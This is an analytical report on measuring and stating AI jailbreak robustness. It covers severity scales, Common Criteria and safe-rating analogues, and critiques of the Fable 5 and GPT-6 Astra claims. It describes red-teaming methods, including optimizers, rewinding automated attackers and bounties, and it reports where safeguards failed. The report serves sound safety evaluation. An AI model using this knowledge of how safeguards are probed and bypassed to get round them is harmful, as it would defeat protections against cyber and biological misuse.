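Anthropic has proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version it published in July 2026 scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What a high score means | Effort it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond the tools they already have | None |
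| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works on many targets and tasks | None directly |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique can mount an attack with little work or prompting skill | Reuse |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Discovering or obtaining the technique |

The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

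An assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, because a single output is very dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer can't fix the weakness soon. This rule makes it harder for a company to understate an embarrassing finding. However, an assessor can still choose low scores when calculating the level, and the scoring requires a lot of judgement.

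Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 in software used worldwide. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A model that finds it today gives attackers nothing new, because every security scanner already detects it.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would score CJS-0. An official who believed the technique could also uncover harder flaws would give it a higher score. With the scale, both sides would have known which question to test, though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute. The score would also be easier to trust if someone other than the affected developer assigned it.

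Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4 and counted equally. A devastating universal technique that only one expert team knew and could use would score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A public, easy technique with a slight and narrow benefit would score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The first could become a disaster if it leaked, while the second might remain a nuisance. Assessors could raise the first one's level, but they would be using their discretion instead of the calculation.

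Just before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed a different set of axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only on a single message or also during long agentic tasks, so it would have captured the UK institute's progress from single messages to agentic tasks. Diffusion combines the effort of obtaining a technique with the effort of reproducing it. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content they extract, their "blast radius" and how easily an attacker can redirect them to other subjects. None of these components measures how many hours the attacker spends.

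### Scoring a jailbreak that is easy only with a tool

If a technique succeeds about once in 500 attempts, a person making one attempt a minute would need more than eight hours of tedious work per success. A program making one attempt every ten seconds would need less than an hour and a half, and the person running it could do something else in the meantime.

Under Anthropic's scale, two careful assessors could give the same technique very different scores for ease of weaponization, depending on which of these they have in mind. The June outline gives low scores to jailbreaks that need many retries, a rule that would apply with or without the program. But both versions define the axis by human effort, which is high without the program and close to zero with it.

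The program also makes discoverability harder to score. If the assessor treats it as part of the technique, a private program keeps the discoverability score low until somebody releases it. If the assessor leaves it out, the ease score describes people working by hand and underestimates the danger from any group that has the program. If an optimizer can find the technique overnight, attackers could easily rediscover it even if nobody had published it. Anthropic gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work, and a new tool could make that score wrong.

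Anthropic already measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Applying the same rule to the two effort axes would solve most of this problem. The assessor would assume the best tool that the relevant attackers could get, name it in the assessment, and rescore the jailbreak when a better tool appeared. CNAS's diffusion axis accounts for new tools more simply, because a tool that lets more people reproduce a jailbreak directly raises the jailbreak's score.

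## How to state a robustness claim

Security researchers disagree about whether a robustness claim should include attacker effort. Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defence breaks, and they assume, as is standard in cryptography, that the attacker has ample resources and knows the design. If a tester limits the attacker's computing power, a low success rate may be due more to the limit than to the defence.

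Nasr and colleagues' position does leave room for effort, because encryption relies on it. Anyone could read an encrypted message by trying every key, but at a billion billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years. They object to putting a day's work by a cluster of processors in the same class. They could add that a universal jailbreak works for everyone who has a copy, whereas guessing one key doesn't help anyone guess the next.

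Effort claims are useful because when testers break every model they test, as the UK AI Security Institute had, a yes-or-no result can't show whether months of work on a classifier achieved anything. Jailbreaks that require more effort also give the developer more time to respond, which is why Anthropic wanted any remaining Fable 5 jailbreaks to be "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to stop them before people used them at scale.

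This benefit depends on somebody watching and responding in the meantime. The yes-or-no question therefore suits defences that nobody can monitor or repair, such as the safeguards of an open-weight model. It also suits agents that could do irreversible harm the first time an attack succeeds and research papers that propose a new type of defence. Effort is more useful for comparing hosted models, deciding whether to launch one and checking whether a patch helped. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that a classifier is still useful against casual attackers if a determined one can beat it.

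### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Other fields have had standard ways to state attacker effort for decades. Governments use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to certify the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators add up points for five factors to rate the "attack potential" an attack requires.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
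| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total up to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate", 20 to 24 is "high" and 25 or more is "beyond high". If an expert needs more than six months but only public knowledge, unlimited access and ordinary equipment, the attack scores 25, with 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. A product with a workable attack in the basic range gets no rating.

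Most of the factors apply easily to AI models. Knowledge covers whether attackers know how the classifiers work, and the window of opportunity covers query limits and account bans. A custom optimizer would probably count as specialized equipment, and a purpose-trained attacker like GPT-Red as bespoke equipment. If somebody released GPT-Red for anyone to download, its 7 points would fall to 0, even though the model under attack had not changed.

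But the time scale is much too coarse for current models. The UK institute's 10-minute and 7-hour jailbreaks both score 0 for time. Even with 6 points for expertise, the slower attack would be in the basic range unless it also needed special knowledge or equipment.

Common Criteria evaluators score the different routes to the same break and keep the lowest total, because an attacker can often trade expertise for time or equipment. This rule is worth copying because a developer that followed it couldn't report only how long an attack takes by hand if a program makes it easier. The smart card version of the scheme also scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, which is close to the distinction between discovery and reuse effort.

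### Working minutes for safes

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under a standard called UL 687. Each class sets how many minutes a safe must resist a skilled team using specified tools.

| Class | Working time | Tools | Parts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Hand tools, picks, portable power tools, carbide drills | Door and front |
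| TL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | Door and front |
| TL-30X6 | 30 minutes | As for TL-30 | All six sides |
| TRTL-30X6 | 30 minutes | As for TL-30, plus cutting torches | All six sides |
| TRTL-60X6 | 60 minutes | As for TL-30, plus cutting torches | All six sides |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 minutes | As for TL-30, plus torches and explosives | All six sides |

The standard also defines success. For a TL-15 safe, the team must open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front. The clock runs only while the team is working on the safe, so planning and rest don't count.

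A buyer can compare the minutes in a safe's rating with how long a guard takes to answer the alarm. Anthropic reasons similarly about slow jailbreaks, but safes differ from AI models in several ways. Opening one safe leaves every other safe of the same design closed, so the next burglar needs the same tools and time. A jailbreak may take seven hours to find, then a few minutes for each later user to apply. A safe's rating also excludes planning, which may be most of the work in finding a new jailbreak, so the rating is closer to a measure of the effort of reusing a jailbreak.

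A burglar also has to stay at the safe until it opens, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak can stop when an account attracts attention and continue the next week from another one. A safe's rating stays meaningful for years because drills improve slowly, but a list of AI tools can be out of date within months.

### What a claim should contain

A jailbreak claim should begin with the exact system, the test dates and the safeguards that were switched on. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the UK's AISI disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results therefore don't reflect public use. Without that statement, a reader could mistake a measurement of the models' capabilities for evidence that their safeguards failed. The date matters because safeguards change quickly. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos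 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026), so test results from early June don't describe quite the same product.

A robustness claim should also state the category of request it covers. Anthropic gives its figure of 1,000 hours in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure is little evidence of how hard it was to get biological help from Fable 5 itself.

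The success criterion should specify how many requests an attack must work on, how good the answers must be and who judges them. Judging rules can change even within one project. The June 2026 version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* counted a success if at least two of three judge models agreed, while a later version required four out of five. Testers of Fable 5 also had to check which model had answered, because Opus 4.8 replied to flagged requests.

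A robustness claim needs one line on the attackers' access and another on their knowledge. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's internals, those who see only its output scores, and those who see only the text it produces. They recommend that companies tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system. Keeping the design secret makes the test more like an ordinary user's situation, but the result may not hold if the design leaks.

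A robustness claim should give the number of attackers, their skills, their total hours, and the median and longest time per person. It should also name the tools and their versions, and state whether people could use other AI models.

A robustness claim should also define its query budget precisely. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated red-teamer that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. To reproduce this budget, another tester would need to know whether the rewound turns count toward the 400. Reported spending should cover the models that write and judge the attacks as well as the target. If the developer exempts testers from bans, it should report how many accounts they would have lost.

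The result needs an uncertainty range, even when no attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues point out that testers can't prove a defence is robust; they can only try hard to break it and fail. The accurate claim is therefore "no jailbreak found" rather than "secure against jailbreaks".

Finally, the claim should state what would make it expire. Any change to the model or its safeguards should trigger a new test, as should a much better attack tool or a published technique that works on similar models. A fixed expiry date, perhaps three months away, would prompt a retest even if nobody noticed a change. Rerunning old jailbreaks can show whether old weaknesses have reopened, but this static test can't renew a claim about adaptive attackers.

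### Three arms with the same budget

A full test needs three arms: people working alone, an optimizer working alone, and both together. A defence can survive the separate tests and still fall quickly to the combination, as it does in the two-stage model. All three arms should use the same model version, requests and judges. The tester should assign people at random to the manual or combined arm, and give the optimizer at least as many queries alone as it gets in the combined arm. Any hours people spend setting up the optimizer should also count as attacker effort.

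Under the Common Criteria rule, the headline figure should come from whichever arm needs the least effort. In that example, the developer should report the combination's 10 hours, along with the cost of the queries, instead of the 50 hours an expert needs by hand. The other two results still help show who could carry out the attack. If the optimizer succeeds alone, anyone who can run a program could do it.

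The arms must also be large enough. If four experts spend ten hours each in an arm and find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the jailbreak rate is still one per 13 hours. Lowering it to one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours in each arm, again with no jailbreaks found. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, the manual and combined arms would then cost $90,000, a modest sum for a company launching a leading model. Recruiting enough skilled people would probably be harder than paying them.

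### Rewriting the Fable 5 claim

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 reports that a bug bounty found "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". SC Media, citing the model's system card, adds that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. The table puts these facts into the proposed form, with "Undisclosed" marking details missing from the launch announcement.

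| Line of the claim | Fable 5 bounty |
|---|---|
| System and date | Fable 5's classifiers, before the launch on June 9, 2026; exact version and test dates undisclosed |
| Requests | Cybersecurity; number and difficulty undisclosed |
| Success criterion | Universal jailbreak; required share of requests and quality of answers undisclosed |
| Access and knowledge | Undisclosed |
| Attackers | Outside participants; number and skill undisclosed |
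| Hours | An estimated 1,000 in total; hours per person undisclosed |
| Tools | Undisclosed |
| Queries and spending | About 100,000 attempts; spending undisclosed |
| Accounts lost | Undisclosed |
| Result | No universal jailbreaks and two task-specific ones |
| Uncertainty | Undisclosed; up to one universal jailbreak per 330 hours if all hours count equally |
| Conditions for retesting | Undisclosed |

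An unknown number of people with unknown skills and tools spent about 1,000 hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They reported two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. That is an average of one narrow jailbreak per 500 hours, with a 95% range of about 140 to 4,100 hours if all hours count equally. This is useful evidence despite the unknowns, and the two narrow jailbreaks make it more useful because Anthropic could compare their rate with the next model's. Such a comparison is difficult when both results are zero.

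Anthropic's other tests partly cover the three arms. According to SC Media, the automated red-teamer with 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the tasks were mostly simple and that it had not seen its production system fail on more complex ones. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single-turn requests and got no harmful help, but this was a static test. The announcement has no separate result for people working with an optimizer. The UK institute may have worked this way when it made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, but Anthropic doesn't describe the institute's methods.

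### Weak and adequate wordings

Any figures added in the better versions below are invented. Each version is shorter than a full claim, but a reader could still see what it covers.

| Weak wording | Adequate wording |
|---|---|
| "Experts could not jailbreak the model." | "Six experts worked 50 hours each with tools of their choice. None found a jailbreak that worked on all ten cybersecurity requests, which is consistent with up to one per 100 hours." |
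| "The model refuses 95% of jailbreak attempts." | "The model refused 95% of 400 known jailbreaks, tried once each. Nobody adapted them to this version." |
| "The patch blocks the technique 99% of the time." | "The patch blocks 99% of single attempts. An optimizer that varied the technique got through on 12 of 20 requests within 1,000 queries." |
| "The new model is much harder to jailbreak." | "With the same requests and attackers of similar skill, the median time rose from 5 hours to 14. Two of the eight people attacking the new model never succeeded." |
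| "Our bounty found no universal jailbreaks." | "Of 90 participants, 11 worked for more than 40 hours. None reported a universal jailbreak, and outside experts with an optimizer found one in 26 hours." |

In the last example, the bounty's result stays the same, but the extra clause reverses the impression it gives.

### What developers reported in late 2026

Some recent claims resemble the weak wordings. In September 2026 OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this claim on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, including new rounds with its latest automated attackers. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

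That is a large improvement per attempt. But if every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, an attacker with ten tries would still succeed 59% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Estimating effort from the per-attempt figure requires a query budget.

The claim also soon became outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, about eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card's highlights include regressions in jailbreak resistance, after which OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this openly, as Mowshowitz observes. But the highlight doesn't give the size of the regressions, so readers can't tell from it how much of the lost resistance the adjustment restored. OpenAI also rates both models as meeting its "Critical"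 threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, so the missing effort figure matters more than it would for a weaker model.

SecureBio, an outside tester, gives the best example of stating versions in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The report lists when SecureBio received access, when it reported its findings and which safeguards each variant had. SecureBio started on October 26 and found that an early variant, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

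A tester who tried only the production system would have seen no problem, even though one layer provided nearly all the protection. Reporting each layer separately shows how much protection would be lost if a single classifier failed. SecureBio's published summary reports how often the models refused, but not how long a skilled attacker would need to get past them.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, again shares its underlying model with a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2. The difference between the two versions is a reasonable first estimate of what a Fable jailbreak would give an attacker.

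Anthropic already measures part of that gain in working time. In an exercise quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing participants' submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a Fable 5.2 jailbreak took 30 hours to find and saved 15 working days, or about 120 hours, the attacker would recover that time on the first project. This comparison is rough because it relies on graders' estimates for one exercise, and a jailbroken model may give worse answers. Still, publishing the hours a jailbreak saves alongside the hours it takes to find would make both figures more informative.

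### Official guidance

In early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The institute recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, describe its plan, collect evidence, arrange to reassess the safeguards after release, and explain whether all this is enough. Setting the requirement first matters because a developer that chooses its success criterion after seeing the results can nearly always find one it has met.

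Later that year the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, gave advice on bounties and other disclosure programmes in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend defining the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They also recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. A robustness claim could cite those identifiers so that later testers could confirm that each reported jailbreak had stopped working.

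The agencies also sensibly advise developers to review their safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before opening a programme. Participants then attack a system whose easiest weaknesses are already gone, so their hours should not go into the same average as the internal team's. A claim should include when each group started and what the developer had fixed by then.

They warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. Effort is similarly hard to judge when a developer licenses one model to several companies, because a jailbreak that takes 20 hours in an app that bans suspicious accounts might take two hours in an app that never checks for them.
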